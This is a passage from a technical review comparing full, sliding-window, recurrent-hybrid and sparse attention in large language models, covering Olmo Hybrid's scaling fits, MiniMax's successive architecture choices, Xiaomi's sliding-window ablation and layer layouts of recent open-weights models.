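The intervals for $B$ don't overlap, and Merrill and colleagues call this their most robust finding. If $B$ were the only difference, the transformer would need $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}\approx1.8$ times as many tokens to reach the same loss. But the hybrid also has a higher $E$, which raises its loss and matters more as training continues and the data term shrinks.

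The researchers used the free fit to project how many tokens each architecture would need to reach a loss of 2.474, the lowest in these runs.

| Model size | Transformer | Hybrid | Saving factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 777B tokens | 587B tokens | 1.32 | 0.67–4.02 |
| 3B | 90B | 57B | 1.57 | 1.11–2.50 |
| 7B | 35B | 21B | 1.68 | 0.91–3.47 |
| 13B | 22B | 12B | 1.75 | 0.84–4.12 |
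| 30B | 13B | 7B | 1.82 | 0.77–4.98 |
| 70B | 9B | 5B | 1.89 | 0.71–5.81 |

A factor of 1 means no saving, and every interval except the one for 3B includes 1. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the method treats the five measurements at each model size as independent even though they come from one training run.

The fixed loss target is a larger problem. A 70B model reaches the target of 2.474 after 9 billion tokens, or about one token for every eight parameters, and nobody stops training that early. For a 70B model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the constants of the free fit imply that the transformer would need more than twice as many tokens as the hybrid, while those of the second fit imply that it would need only about 7% more.

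The 7B models partly test these fits. For the end of pretraining, the second fit predicts losses within about 0.005 of each other, while the free fit predicts that the hybrid's loss will be about 0.02 lower. The actual losses were 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid and 2.17 for Olmo 3. This supports the free fit, unless the better data mix produced part of the difference.

In both fits, the hybrid's lead comes from learning faster from data. With unlimited data, neither fit predicts a clearly lower loss for a 7B hybrid than for a 7B transformer. This resembles Qiao and colleagues' finding that efficient layers have more effect on how soon a hybrid learns than on what it can eventually learn. For a small model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, a faster start may make little difference by the end of training.

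### Long prompts and post-training

After pretraining, Merrill and colleagues extended Olmo 3 to longer contexts with YaRN, which rescales the position encoding. For Olmo Hybrid, they tried both YaRN and DroPE, which removes the encoding. The table gives RULER scores.

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
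| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

*Olmo Hybrid* highlights a 14.1-point lead over Olmo 3 at 64K. When both models use the same context-extension method, the lead is 6.0 points. The other 8.1 points come from removing the hybrid's position encoding (DroPE), as in Kimi Linear. Merrill and colleagues report no DroPE result for Olmo 3.

Olmo 3 is ahead by 3 points at 4K, where its windows cover essentially the whole prompt. The hybrid takes the lead at 8K, the first length in the table that clearly exceeds the windows. One would expect this pattern if the hybrid's long-context advantage were an advantage over sliding windows, and it is not evidence that the hybrid would beat full attention at 64K. The hybrid's full-attention layers are essential to its scores. Falcon Mamba, a linear 7B model trained on about as many tokens, scored 68.2 at 4K and zero at 64K.

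Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, gave mixed results. The researchers applied most of Olmo 3's recipe to the hybrid. The table shows the hybrid's lead over Olmo 3, in points, after training on worked-out reasoning and after the final stage, which trained the models to prefer better answers.

| Test | After reasoning training | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +5.6 | +4.5 |
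| AlpacaEval (quality of open-ended answers) | +5.1 | +13.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | +0.5 | −12.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | −3.4 | −13.4 |
| AIME 2025 | −2.4 | −10.2 |

Olmo Hybrid kept its advantage in knowledge but fell behind on long mathematical reasoning. Kimi Linear did better than its baseline on such problems, so this is unlikely to be a general weakness of hybrids. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the training data, made for Olmo 3, suited the hybrid less well. They also had to turn off a software optimisation to get good scores, possibly because small rounding errors accumulate in the recurrent state. At 32K tokens, the hybrid generated text 14% faster than Olmo 3 with the optimisation on, but 15% slower with it off.

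### From expressive power to scaling laws

Merrill and colleagues theorize that hybrids learn more from each token because they can represent computations that neither of their layer types can represent alone. They argue that this ability lowers the loss even on ordinary text.

The argument starts with state tracking, which means following a value through a series of updates. For example, a program might set five variables and then swap pairs of them many times. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps as it processes the text. If $\mathsf{TC}^0\neq\mathsf{NC}^1$, a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can follow such swaps for arbitrarily long programs.

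A recurrent layer updates its state at every token, so it can apply the swaps one by one if its update rule allows a swap. The standard Gated DeltaNet rule doesn't. Olmo Hybrid therefore doubles $\beta_t$ in the part of the rule that erases old content. For a key $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the strongest possible erasure changes from the matrix on the left to the one on the right:

$$I-kk^\top=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-2kk^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

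The left matrix replaces two stored values with their average, so the difference between them is lost. The right matrix swaps the two values and, unlike the left matrix, has a negative eigenvalue.

Merrill and colleagues combine state tracking with recall, the known weakness of a fixed-size state, in a task called state-based recall. A program stores a long list of bits, sets variables to positions in that list, and swaps the variables many times. The model must then output the bit at one variable's position. They prove that a hybrid can solve the task at any length because its recurrent layers track the swaps and its attention layers retrieve the bit. A recurrent model alone can't solve it, and neither can a transformer if the conjecture is true.

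They then trained four-layer models on all three tasks. The table gives accuracy at the hardest setting, with 128 updates, 128 stored bits, or both.

| Task | Guessing | Transformer | Linear model | Hybrid | Hybrid without negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 20% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Recall | 50% | 96% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| State-based recall | 50% | 54% | 64% | 100% | 57% |

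The results match the theory well, but ordinary text contains few programs of this kind. To connect the results to language modelling, the researchers extended an existing model of scaling laws that treats language as a huge collection of small tasks. The tasks' frequencies follow a power law, so a few are very common and most are rare. A language model learns a task once it has appeared $T$ times in the training data, so more data lets the model learn rarer tasks, and the average loss falls as a smooth power law.

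Merrill and colleagues add that an architecture cannot express some fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tasks. It can still approximate them by memorising many cases, but this takes $T'$ examples, with $T'>T$. If the approximation eventually becomes as good as the real solution, the data term of the scaling law is

$$B\propto(1-\varepsilon)\,T^{\beta}+\varepsilon\,T'^{\beta}$$

A more expressive architecture has a smaller $\varepsilon$ and therefore a smaller $B$. The exponent $\beta$ doesn't change, because it depends only on how common the tasks are. The theory thus predicts a constant offset in the data term, which the second fit also suggests.

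The size of the offset is harder to explain. The transformer's $B$ is 13% higher than the hybrid's. If the transformer needs ten times as many examples for tasks it can't express, then with $\beta=0.22$ it would have to be unable to express about 20% of tasks to produce this gap, even if the hybrid can express them all. If it needs a thousand times as many examples, the share is still about 4%. Some tasks in ordinary text may well require state tracking, but nobody has measured how many.

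The ablations count more directly against the theory. The small hybrid failed at state tracking without negative eigenvalues, so by this argument it should also scale worse without them. But the 1B hybrid language models performed practically the same, scoring 0.669 bits per byte with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without (lower is better). Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the possible conflict and note that the simpler layer may have advantages that theorists haven't proved.

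KDA raises the same doubt. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) derives that KDA's eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 under the usual gate settings, yet Kimi Linear beat full attention. A hybrid with Mamba-2, which can't express this kind of state tracking, did worse than the transformer at 1B, as the theory predicts. But Mamba-2 also lacks the delta rule, and that could be why it did worse. Training stability could also explain the 7B hybrid's advantage over Olmo 3, because the hybrid had far fewer sudden gradient jumps.

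### Chains of lookups

Full attention can also have an advantage in expressive power. Some questions require several lookups in a row, each using the result of the one before. A prompt might list employees' managers, managers' offices and the offices' phone numbers, then ask which number reaches Ana's manager. A proof presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, shows that a hybrid with too few full-attention layers can't solve this kind of multi-step problem, even with many more linear layers.

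A hybrid needs enough full-attention layers to have all the abilities of a transformer and some more. A 3:1 hybrid has a quarter as many of these layers as a transformer of the same depth, so for long enough chains it loses some ability that its recurrent layers can't restore.

Both theoretical results concern what a model can do before it produces its next token. A model that writes down intermediate results can spread a long chain, or a long series of swaps, over many tokens. How much either limit matters in practice therefore depends on how often text requires such work in a single step, which the theorems can't establish. In the Kimi Linear experiments, full attention scores slightly higher on Frames and LongBench v2, which involve combining information, but a gap of a point or two in one run is weak evidence that the hybrid lacks an ability.

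### What each baseline can establish

Kimi Linear directly compares a full-attention model with a hybrid that uses full attention in a quarter of its layers, each with 3 billion active parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The hybrid did at least as well on short text and better on average at 128K. Both models had about 470 training tokens per active parameter, so the result doesn't depend on undertraining. The comparison's main weakness is that the company that designed KDA ran it only once, and nobody has published a repeat at that size.

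Olmo Hybrid's 7B run supports a similar conclusion for short text, where Olmo 3's 4,096-token attention windows hardly restrict it, though the change in training data makes the size of the advantage uncertain. For long text, the run shows only that a few full-attention layers work better when combined with Gated DeltaNet than with those windows. The smaller scaling runs probably compare the hybrid with full attention, but they stop at 1 billion parameters and mostly measure ordinary loss. Retraining Olmo 3 7B on Olmo Hybrid's data, with full attention in every layer, would show how much of the 64K result comes from the windows.

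## MiniMax's return to full attention and its move to sparse attention

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, has used a different attention design in each of three successive generations of its language models. MiniMax-Text-01 (January 2025) combined recurrent and full-attention layers, M2 (October 2025) used full attention in every layer, and M3 (June 2026) uses sparse attention in almost all of its layers. MiniMax's published tests support a narrower conclusion than that of some commentators, who took M2's design as proof that efficient architectures fail at scale. Part of the case for M2's design also rests on results that the company has described but not published.

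### The tests behind Text-01

Most of Text-01's layers use Lightning Attention, a recurrent layer whose state decays at a fixed rate. Every eighth layer uses full attention, so 10 of the 80 layers can attend directly to every earlier token. The model has 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active for each token.

The technical report, *MiniMax-01* (2025), compares this design with full attention at much smaller sizes. The researchers trained models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, with a context of 8,192 tokens, a setup close to that of Shen and colleagues. They fitted the loss as a power law in compute:

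$$L_{\text{full}}=3.71\,C^{-0.0798},\qquad L_{\text{hybrid}}=3.48\,C^{-0.0763}$$

At $C=1$ the hybrid's predicted loss is 6.2% lower. Full attention has the larger exponent, so a hundredfold increase in compute reduces the lead to 4.7%. These fits are shaky, however, because the exponents for the best model size and the best amount of data add up to 1.14 for the hybrid and 1.22 for full attention. They should add up to about 1, since training compute is roughly proportional to model size times training tokens. The researchers also used one learning rate for every model size.

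Models with only Lightning Attention matched full attention on most tasks but did badly on a needle-in-a-haystack test, where the hybrid did better than full attention. *MiniMax-01* attributes the hybrid's better result to memory size, arguing that full attention, rewritten as a recurrence, carries only a vector from step to step, while a Lightning layer carries a matrix. That comparison leaves out the KV cache, which full attention rereads for every new token, so it can't explain the better retrieval.

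The largest controlled comparison used two mixture-of-experts models with 28 billion parameters, 5 billion active, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. The hybrid scored higher on six of eight benchmarks, including BBH (32.2 against 28.2), MATH (6.8 against 4.6) and MMLU (49.5 against 49.3). None of the eight is a long-context test.

MiniMax compared the full-size Text-01 only with other companies' models. Text-01 scored 91.0% on RULER at 1 million tokens, compared with 85.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is impressive for a model with only ten full-attention layers, but without a full-attention model trained on the same data, nobody can tell how much the Lightning layers hurt performance, if at all.

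### A deficit without published numbers

Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gives the company's reasons for returning to full attention in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* He writes that the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench, but at larger scale it showed clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts in turn. The team then developed proxy metrics, tests that take less compute and were meant to reveal this weakness early, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun did not know whether the proxies would still predict real performance in larger models, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody had tested for.

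*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the technical report that followed in May 2026, repeats this account. Neither document gives a score for the deficit, the name of the test or the model size at which the deficit appeared. Of the four benchmarks on which the designs seemed to tie, *MiniMax-01* has controlled results for MMLU, BBH and MATH but not for LongBench.

The account is still credible. MiniMax had rebuilt its training and serving software around Lightning Attention and had announced plans to remove the remaining full-attention layers, so it had good reason to want the hybrid to work. The theory of chained lookups also predicts a multi-hop deficit in a model with too few full-attention layers. But MiniMax's account concerns a hybrid that uses full attention in only one layer of eight and whose recurrent layers fade all stored information at a fixed rate. Kimi Linear uses full attention in twice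 that share of its layers, and its recurrent layers learn what to forget, so MiniMax's experience is only weak evidence against such designs.

### Sliding windows at M2's scale

M2 has 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active, and was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens. For this model MiniMax also tried replacing some full attention with sliding windows, and this time it published numbers. The team converted a model already pretrained with full attention into these hybrids, then continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The variants differed in their ratio of window to full attention and in their position encoding. Some alternated whole layers, and others mixed both kinds of attention within a layer. The team also tried adding sink tokens, which absorb a head's unneeded attention.

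*The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that every variant got worse at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and in-context learning (learning a task from material in the prompt). It gives pretraining scores for one hybrid but omits its window size and ratio.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, several needles, 32K | 99.0 | 99.0 |
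| RULER, most common words, 32K | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several needles, 128K | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 128K | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| HELMET, in-context learning | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| MTOB, Kalamang to English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| MTOB, English to Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The two models tie on short prompts and on retrieval at 32K. At 128K the hybrid falls behind, most of all when counting words across the whole prompt. The largest relative losses are on MTOB, in which a model learns to translate Kalamang, a language with very little text online, from a grammar book in its prompt. *MiniMax-01* reports that those prompts are about 81,000 tokens long with half the book and 133,000 with all of it. The table has no multi-hop test, so that part of the claim again lacks published numbers.

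After both models were trained to follow instructions, the gap between them grew on tasks longer than 32K tokens, according to the M2 report, while differences on shorter tasks were small and didn't consistently favor either model. The published scores show a less regular pattern. Full attention led on five of seven agent benchmarks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, and averaged 45.8 against the hybrid's 43.7. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, it scored 54.7 against 50.2. But on two customer-service tests from the same suite, the hybrid was 11.5 points worse on one and 5.2 points better on the other. The 1.9-point gap on GAIA amounts to two questions out of 103. The report doesn't give the typical prompt length of each benchmark, and its table omits the long-document tests that the text mentions, so the pretraining table is still the clearest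 published evidence that the hybrid does worse at long context.

Sun attributes the failure to the conversion. Retrieval heads, and the induction heads that continue a repeated pattern, form early in pretraining, and further training hardly changes them. A conversion that limits such a head to a window of recent text cuts it off from the earlier text it had learned to search. The team tried to identify these heads and leave them with full attention, but could not find them all.

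### Engineering barriers

M2's designers also had engineering reasons for choosing full attention. Its software has been optimised for years, while many recurrent layers spend so much time moving data in and out of memory that much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity goes unused, even in training. Sun estimates that linear attention should in theory need less compute than full attention from a few thousand tokens onwards, but lists three problems that a company has to solve before this happens in practice.

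One problem is numerical precision. A recurrent layer rewrites its state at every token, so rounding errors can accumulate, which makes it risky to store the state in fewer bits. A KV cache entry is written only once, so its rounding error does not grow. MiniMax had already run into precision trouble with M1, a reasoning model that uses Lightning Attention. During reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities in training did not match those it produced when generating text. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes fixing this by switching the output layer to 32-bit numbers, so the episode is not clear evidence of a fault in the recurrent layers.

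Prefix caching is harder with recurrent layers. In a long conversation, each new request repeats all the earlier text, and a server saves work by keeping the results of processing it. With full attention, the server can reuse the cache up to whatever token two requests begin to differ at. If they begin to differ at token 6,000 and the server has only the recurrent state from token 10,000, it can't recover the earlier state from the later one, so it needs a copy saved at or before the point where they differ.

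The same difficulty affects speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. When the main model rejects tokens, a full-attention model deletes their entries from its cache, while a recurrent model has to restore an older state. M2 relies on this technique and has three built-in modules for drafting tokens.

Sun considers all three problems solvable. The problems apply mainly to recurrent layers, because a sliding-window layer keeps ordinary keys and values. MiniMax rejected the window hybrids because of their long-context performance.

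### Scholak's reading of the M2 decision

Scholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, argued within days of the post that commentators had misread it. He thought MiniMax had made a sensible choice for a large production model with a deadline, and that the question for efficient attention was "not if, but when". His team builds hybrids, so he had a stake in the answer.

Scholak also makes a practical argument against M2's use of full attention. M2 keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation and performs worse when users remove it, so tens of thousands of extra tokens can build up over many turns. Scholak describes a method called Delethink that lets a full-attention model drop old reasoning in chunks of 8K tokens, but it works for a single chain of thought and doesn't help with reasoning kept across turns. M2 is therefore used for long conversations, where full attention takes a lot of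 compute.

Scholak points to Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron as a way to find the right heads, because it learns where to put full attention. During training, each layer switches at random between several kinds of attention, and a search then picks the best arrangement. With 3 full-attention, 7 sliding-window and 26 linear layers, there are about 30.5 billion possible arrangements. Nvidia had demonstrated the method only on models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, and Scholak concedes that full attention remained the safer choice at M2's size.

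Sun reports that MiniMax lost performance when it converted a full-attention model to use sliding windows. Scholak wrongly describes this as a conversion to a Lightning hybrid. MiniMax has published no failed conversion to Lightning Attention. Scholak is also wrong that prefix caching eliminates the savings from efficient attention. Caching removes most of the computation needed to reprocess old text, but the full-attention cache still takes up memory, and the model still has to read it for every new token.

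### Xiaomi's opposite result

Three months after M2's release, Xiaomi published an ablation in which a sliding-window hybrid matched or beat full attention. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, in which 39 layers use sliding windows of 128 tokens and 9 use full attention.

Each head also has a learned attention sink. Because softmax weights normally add up to one, a head has to attend to something even when nothing in view is relevant, and a window soon leaves behind the first tokens, which usually absorb this surplus. Xiaomi's design, taken from OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss, adds a learned number to the denominator:

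$$s_{ij}=\frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{e^{\text{sink}}+\sum_{j'}e^{a_{ij'}}}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is token $i$'s score for token $j$. If the sink term is nine times as large as the sum beside it, the weights add up to a tenth, and the head contributes very little.

Xiaomi tested the design on models with 32 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens at 8K context and another 40 billion at 32K. Both hybrids in the table have sinks.

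| Test | Full attention | 128-token windows | 512-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.3 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| BBH | 54.7 | 56.1 | 54.9 |
| RULER, 32K | 89.4 | 89.4 | 84.7 |
| NoLiMa (needles worded unlike the question) | 49.7 | 51.2 | 38.5 |
| MRCR (similar items in a long chat) | 32.5 | 34.4 | 19.6 |
| GSM-Infinite (mathematics in long, noisy text) | 12.3 | 17.3 | 17.2 |

Without sinks, the 128-token hybrid scored 54.9 on MMLU and 52.4 on BBH, below full attention on both. After training on worked-out reasoning, the hybrid with sinks averaged 46.3 on mathematics, code and science questions, compared with 42.4 for full attention. Hybrids with larger windows scored lower on three of the four long-context tests, consistent with Qiao and colleagues' account of how large windows slow the learning of retrieval.

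The released model retrieved several needles with 96.7% accuracy at 256K tokens. Its score on GSM-Infinite fell from 37.7 at 16K to 29.0 at 128K, while the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which uses sparse attention, fell from 50.4 to 25.7. Xiaomi suggests that sparse attention has an inherent disadvantage on such tasks. But the score of Kimi K2, which uses full attention, fell even more steeply, from 34.6 to 8.8, so differences in training could easily account for these results.

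### Which differences could explain the disagreement

| | MiniMax's trials for M2 | Xiaomi's ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 230B parameters, 9.8B active | 32B parameters, all active |
| Origin of the hybrid | converted from full attention | trained from scratch |
| Window | unpublished | 128 or 512 tokens |
| Sinks | sink tokens in some variants | learned sink in each head |
| Longest comparison with full attention | 128K | about 32K |

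MiniMax's and Xiaomi's results conflict less than their conclusions do. At 32K, MiniMax's hybrid also tied with full attention on the published retrieval tests. Its losses appeared at 128K, where Xiaomi has published no full-attention control, so Xiaomi's hybrid could match full attention at 32K and still lose to it at 128K.

Attention sinks are an unlikely explanation. In Xiaomi's ablation, removing them hurt short benchmarks such as MMLU, on which MiniMax's hybrid showed no loss. This supports Sun's remark that his team's problem "isn't related to attention sinks". The evidence isn't conclusive, because Xiaomi reported no long-context scores without sinks, and a sink token in the text is a different mechanism from a learned number in the softmax.

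The training method is a more plausible explanation. Xiaomi's full-attention layers had to learn retrieval from the start, because layers with 128-token windows can't do it. MiniMax instead converted a trained model, putting windows on heads that had already learned retrieval. But training from scratch isn't enough. For *MiniMax-01*, the company trained 3-billion-parameter hybrids with full attention in every eighth layer and windows of 256 to 1,024 tokens in the rest. They scored 41% to 58% on a needle test, while the Lightning hybrid scored 98%. Those models had larger windows than Xiaomi's, less full attention and apparently no sinks, and any of these differences could have caused the failure.

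The amount of training may also matter. Xiaomi's models saw about nine tokens per parameter, less than half the compute-optimal ratio. If small windows mainly help a model learn retrieval sooner, as Qiao and colleagues found, full-attention models might catch up with them or overtake them with more training. Nobody has published the experiment that would settle this, which would train two models for a long time on the same data, one with full attention throughout and one with 128-token windows and sinks from the start, and test both at 128K.

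### How MiniMax Sparse Attention chooses tokens

Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe the form of sparse attention that M3 uses. Sun is one of the authors.

The layer divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small index branch gives every earlier token a score, using its own short queries and keys, and rates each block by its best token:

$$M_b=\max_{j\in\text{block }b}\frac{q^{\text{idx}}\cdot k_j^{\text{idx}}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{idx}}}}$$

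The layer then selects 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token, and computes exact attention over at most 16 × 128 = 2,048 tokens. Each group of query heads that shares keys and values also shares a selection. The paper's model has four such groups per layer, so one layer can attend to up to four different sets of blocks.

The index branch either selects a block or skips it, so the ordinary training signal can't teach it which blocks to pick. Lai and colleagues instead train it to imitate the main branch's attention weights. They start with 40 billion tokens of full attention, because an untrained index branch would pick blocks almost at random. In early trials, the imitation signal also reached the rest of the model, and scores on short benchmarks fell. The researchers suspect that this training was simplifying the model's attention, since simpler attention is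 easier to imitate, and in the final design they kept the signal from reaching the rest of the model.

The index still compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total cost remains quadratic, with a much smaller constant. For a text of $N$ tokens, the paper gives the attention operations per layer as

$$F_{\text{full}}=2H_qd_hN^2,\qquad F_{\text{sparse}}=H_{kv}d_{\text{idx}}N^2+4H_qd_hN\cdot 2048$$

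The test model has $H_q=64$ query heads of size $d_h=128$ and $H_{kv}=4$ groups. With index vectors of 128 numbers, the formulas reproduce the reported 28.4-fold reduction in attention operations at 1 million tokens. The index scan accounts for 89% of the operations that remain at that length. The reduction is 16-fold at 128K tokens and cannot exceed 32-fold at any length.

### Quality at 128K and speed at 1 million tokens

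Lai and colleagues compared three versions of a model with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. One used full attention, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched to sparse attention for the last 400 billion tokens. The first two had nearly identical loss curves. The full-attention model scored 67.0 on MMLU and 75.0 on RULER at 32K, while the model that used sparse attention almost from the start scored 67.2 and 77.5.

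The comparison at 128K uses the converted model, after about 140 billion more tokens of long-context training.

| Test at 128K | Full attention | Converted sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| HELMET, overall | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| HELMET, in-context learning | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| HELMET, ranking and using retrieved documents | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| RULER, overall | 72.0 | 72.1 |
| RULER, harder needle tasks | 96.6 | 98.9 |
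| RULER, common and frequent words | 46.4 | 45.0 |
| RULER, following chains of variables | 97.8 | 96.8 |

The differences are small and go both ways. In the M2 trials, by contrast, the sliding-window hybrid lost 18 points on the common-words task and 6 on the needle task at this length. This fits Sun's explanation of that failure, because every retrieval head can still attend to distant text after a conversion to sparse attention. Lai and colleagues also trained a smaller model that could attend only to the first block and the most recent tokens. It had the same limit on attended tokens as the sparse model but predicted text from agent tasks less well throughout training.

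Learned sinks did not consistently improve MiniMax's sparse attention. This may not contradict Xiaomi's result, because a sparse layer can still select the block containing the first token, which falls outside a 128-token window in longer texts.

On Nvidia's H800 GPUs, sparse attention processed a prompt of 1 million tokens 14.2 times faster than full attention and generated tokens 7.6 times faster. MiniMax advertises speed-ups of 9 and 15 times for M3, but these are relative to M2, a different model. The paper compares quality only up to 128K tokens, an eighth of the length at which MiniMax reports these speeds. Lai and colleagues list a remaining gap in long-context retrieval as a problem for future work.

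### Selective reading with a complete memory

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that M3 has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. Even if M3 matches full attention at every length, this would not show that a fixed-size memory can do the same.

A sparse layer selects which passages to read for each new token, after the query has arrived. A recurrent layer must select what to keep before then, and Allen-Zhu's linear models seem to have failed the birth-year test at that step. M3 keeps the birth year in its cache, so the index only has to find it.

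MiniMax's sparse attention doesn't shrink the KV cache. In the 109-billion-parameter test model, each token adds 1,024 numbers per layer to the cache, plus 128 for the index key. At two bytes per number, a text of 1 million tokens would take up about 99 gigabytes, compared with 88 for full attention. MiniMax's results are evidence that a model can do well while reading about 2,000 tokens per query in each group of heads, provided that it stores every token in the text and can search them all.

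MiniMax has kept to this approach in its newest model, M4. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that M4 was released in December 2026 and has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. The ifanr article *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) describes how M4 combines sparse attention with solid-state drives to lower its running costs. Drives are much slower than a GPU's own memory but far cheaper per gigabyte, which suits a cache that keeps growing while the model reads only a small part of it at a time.

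## What released models use, and a bet that ends on 1 January 2027

MiniMax is one of several developers that have given up full attention in every layer. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026) gives layer counts for three open-weights model families: Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026) describes two newer releases, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash.

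| Model | Full attention | Sparse attention | Cheaper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 of 36 layers | none | 18 with 128-token windows |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10 of 60 | none | 50 with 1,024-token windows |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 12 of 48 | none | 36 Gated DeltaNet |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | none | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4, Gated DeltaNet |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | none | 11 of 45 | 34 KDA |

The Qwen3.5 and Gemma models accept up to 262K tokens, and gpt-oss-120b accepts 131K. Qwen3.5 keeps the same 3:1 ratio in its 4B and 27B versions.

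The two newest models have no full-attention layers. They keep the 3:1 pattern of earlier hybrids but use sparse attention in place of full attention. 李 sees this as a 2026 trend and cites an earlier example, MiniCPM-SALA from February, which combined Lightning Attention with sparse attention. GLM-5.3-Flash's recurrent layers come from Moonshot's Kimi line, and its sparse layers follow DeepSeek's approach.

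Every model in the table still has layers that can reach any earlier token, as do Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3. The table is a small sample of the 102 models that Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* listed by September 2026, which include DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion. The gallery also includes a linear model, xLSTM, but at 7 billion parameters it is far smaller than the leading models.

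### Can sparse attention replace the last full-attention layers?

Batista and colleagues tested something close to this replacement on trained hybrids without retraining them. During text generation, each restricted layer attends only to the most recent tokens, the first 256 tokens of the text, and a limited number of 32-token pages whose keys best match the current query. In the simplest version, every layer that previously used full attention attends to 256 recent tokens and 1,024 selected ones.

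With that setting, the 122B Qwen3.5 model's average score on 21 long-context datasets stayed within 0.2 points of the original's, and the model generated 256K tokens 2.2 times faster. The method helped much less on gpt-oss-120b, where the same setting slowed generation at 64K tokens. A search for better settings for that model left 14 of its 18 full-attention layers unchanged.

The restriction applies only to generation. The model still processes the prompt with full attention, so every cached key and value comes from layers that could attend to the whole text. The quality tests stop at about 64K tokens and require only short answers, whereas the largest speed-ups are at 256K. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a trained hybrid can answer questions while reading only part of its cache. MiniMax's controlled runs are better evidence on whether a model can learn equally well with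 sparse attention from the start.

### Why adoption is weak evidence of equal quality

Developers choose an architecture for what it costs to run as well as for its quality, so the many hybrids in the table don't show that hybrids are as good as full attention. Batista and colleagues' speed measurements show how strong the cost motive is. Serving four conversations at once, the unmodified 122B Qwen3.5 model averaged 690 tokens per second over the first 16K tokens and 291 over 256K, a fall of 58%, even though only a quarter of its layers have full attention. A company that serves long conversations might reasonably accept a slightly worse model to avoid an even larger slowdown.

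Outsiders usually can't tell how a released hybrid compares with full attention, because developers seldom publish a full-attention model of the same size trained on the same data. A released model's scores also reflect its data and post-training as much as its layers. A good hybrid therefore shows that the design can produce good results, but not what full attention would have achieved with the same budget.

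李's account of MiniMax shows what else goes into such a decision. Zhong Yiran, who led the architecture work on MiniMax-01, recalls being about 99% confident that linear attention would work at scale, and guesses that the company's founder put the chance at about half. Even so, the project would take more than 80% of the company's research and development resources. The team ran roughly 3,700 pretraining experiments before the main run. 李 attributes the later move from full to sparse attention to agents, which accumulate search results, code and error messages over many steps, making full attention too expensive. Because that reason concerns cost, the move doesn't imply that MiniMax had changed its mind about quality.

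The layers that developers keep are more informative than the ones they drop. Developers would save money by removing every layer that can attend to the whole text, so if they keep some, they probably found that removing them made the model worse. For example, according to 李, MiniMax's purely linear model of about 15 billion parameters performed nearly as well as a transformer, but the team put some full attention back when retrieval problems appeared at larger scale.

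Even this evidence is weaker than the number of companies suggests, because developers copy one another. Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Olmo Hybrid and GLM-5.3-Flash all have about three recurrent layers for each layer of another kind, but their developers did not all independently find that this ratio was best.

### Subquadratic's 12-million-token claim

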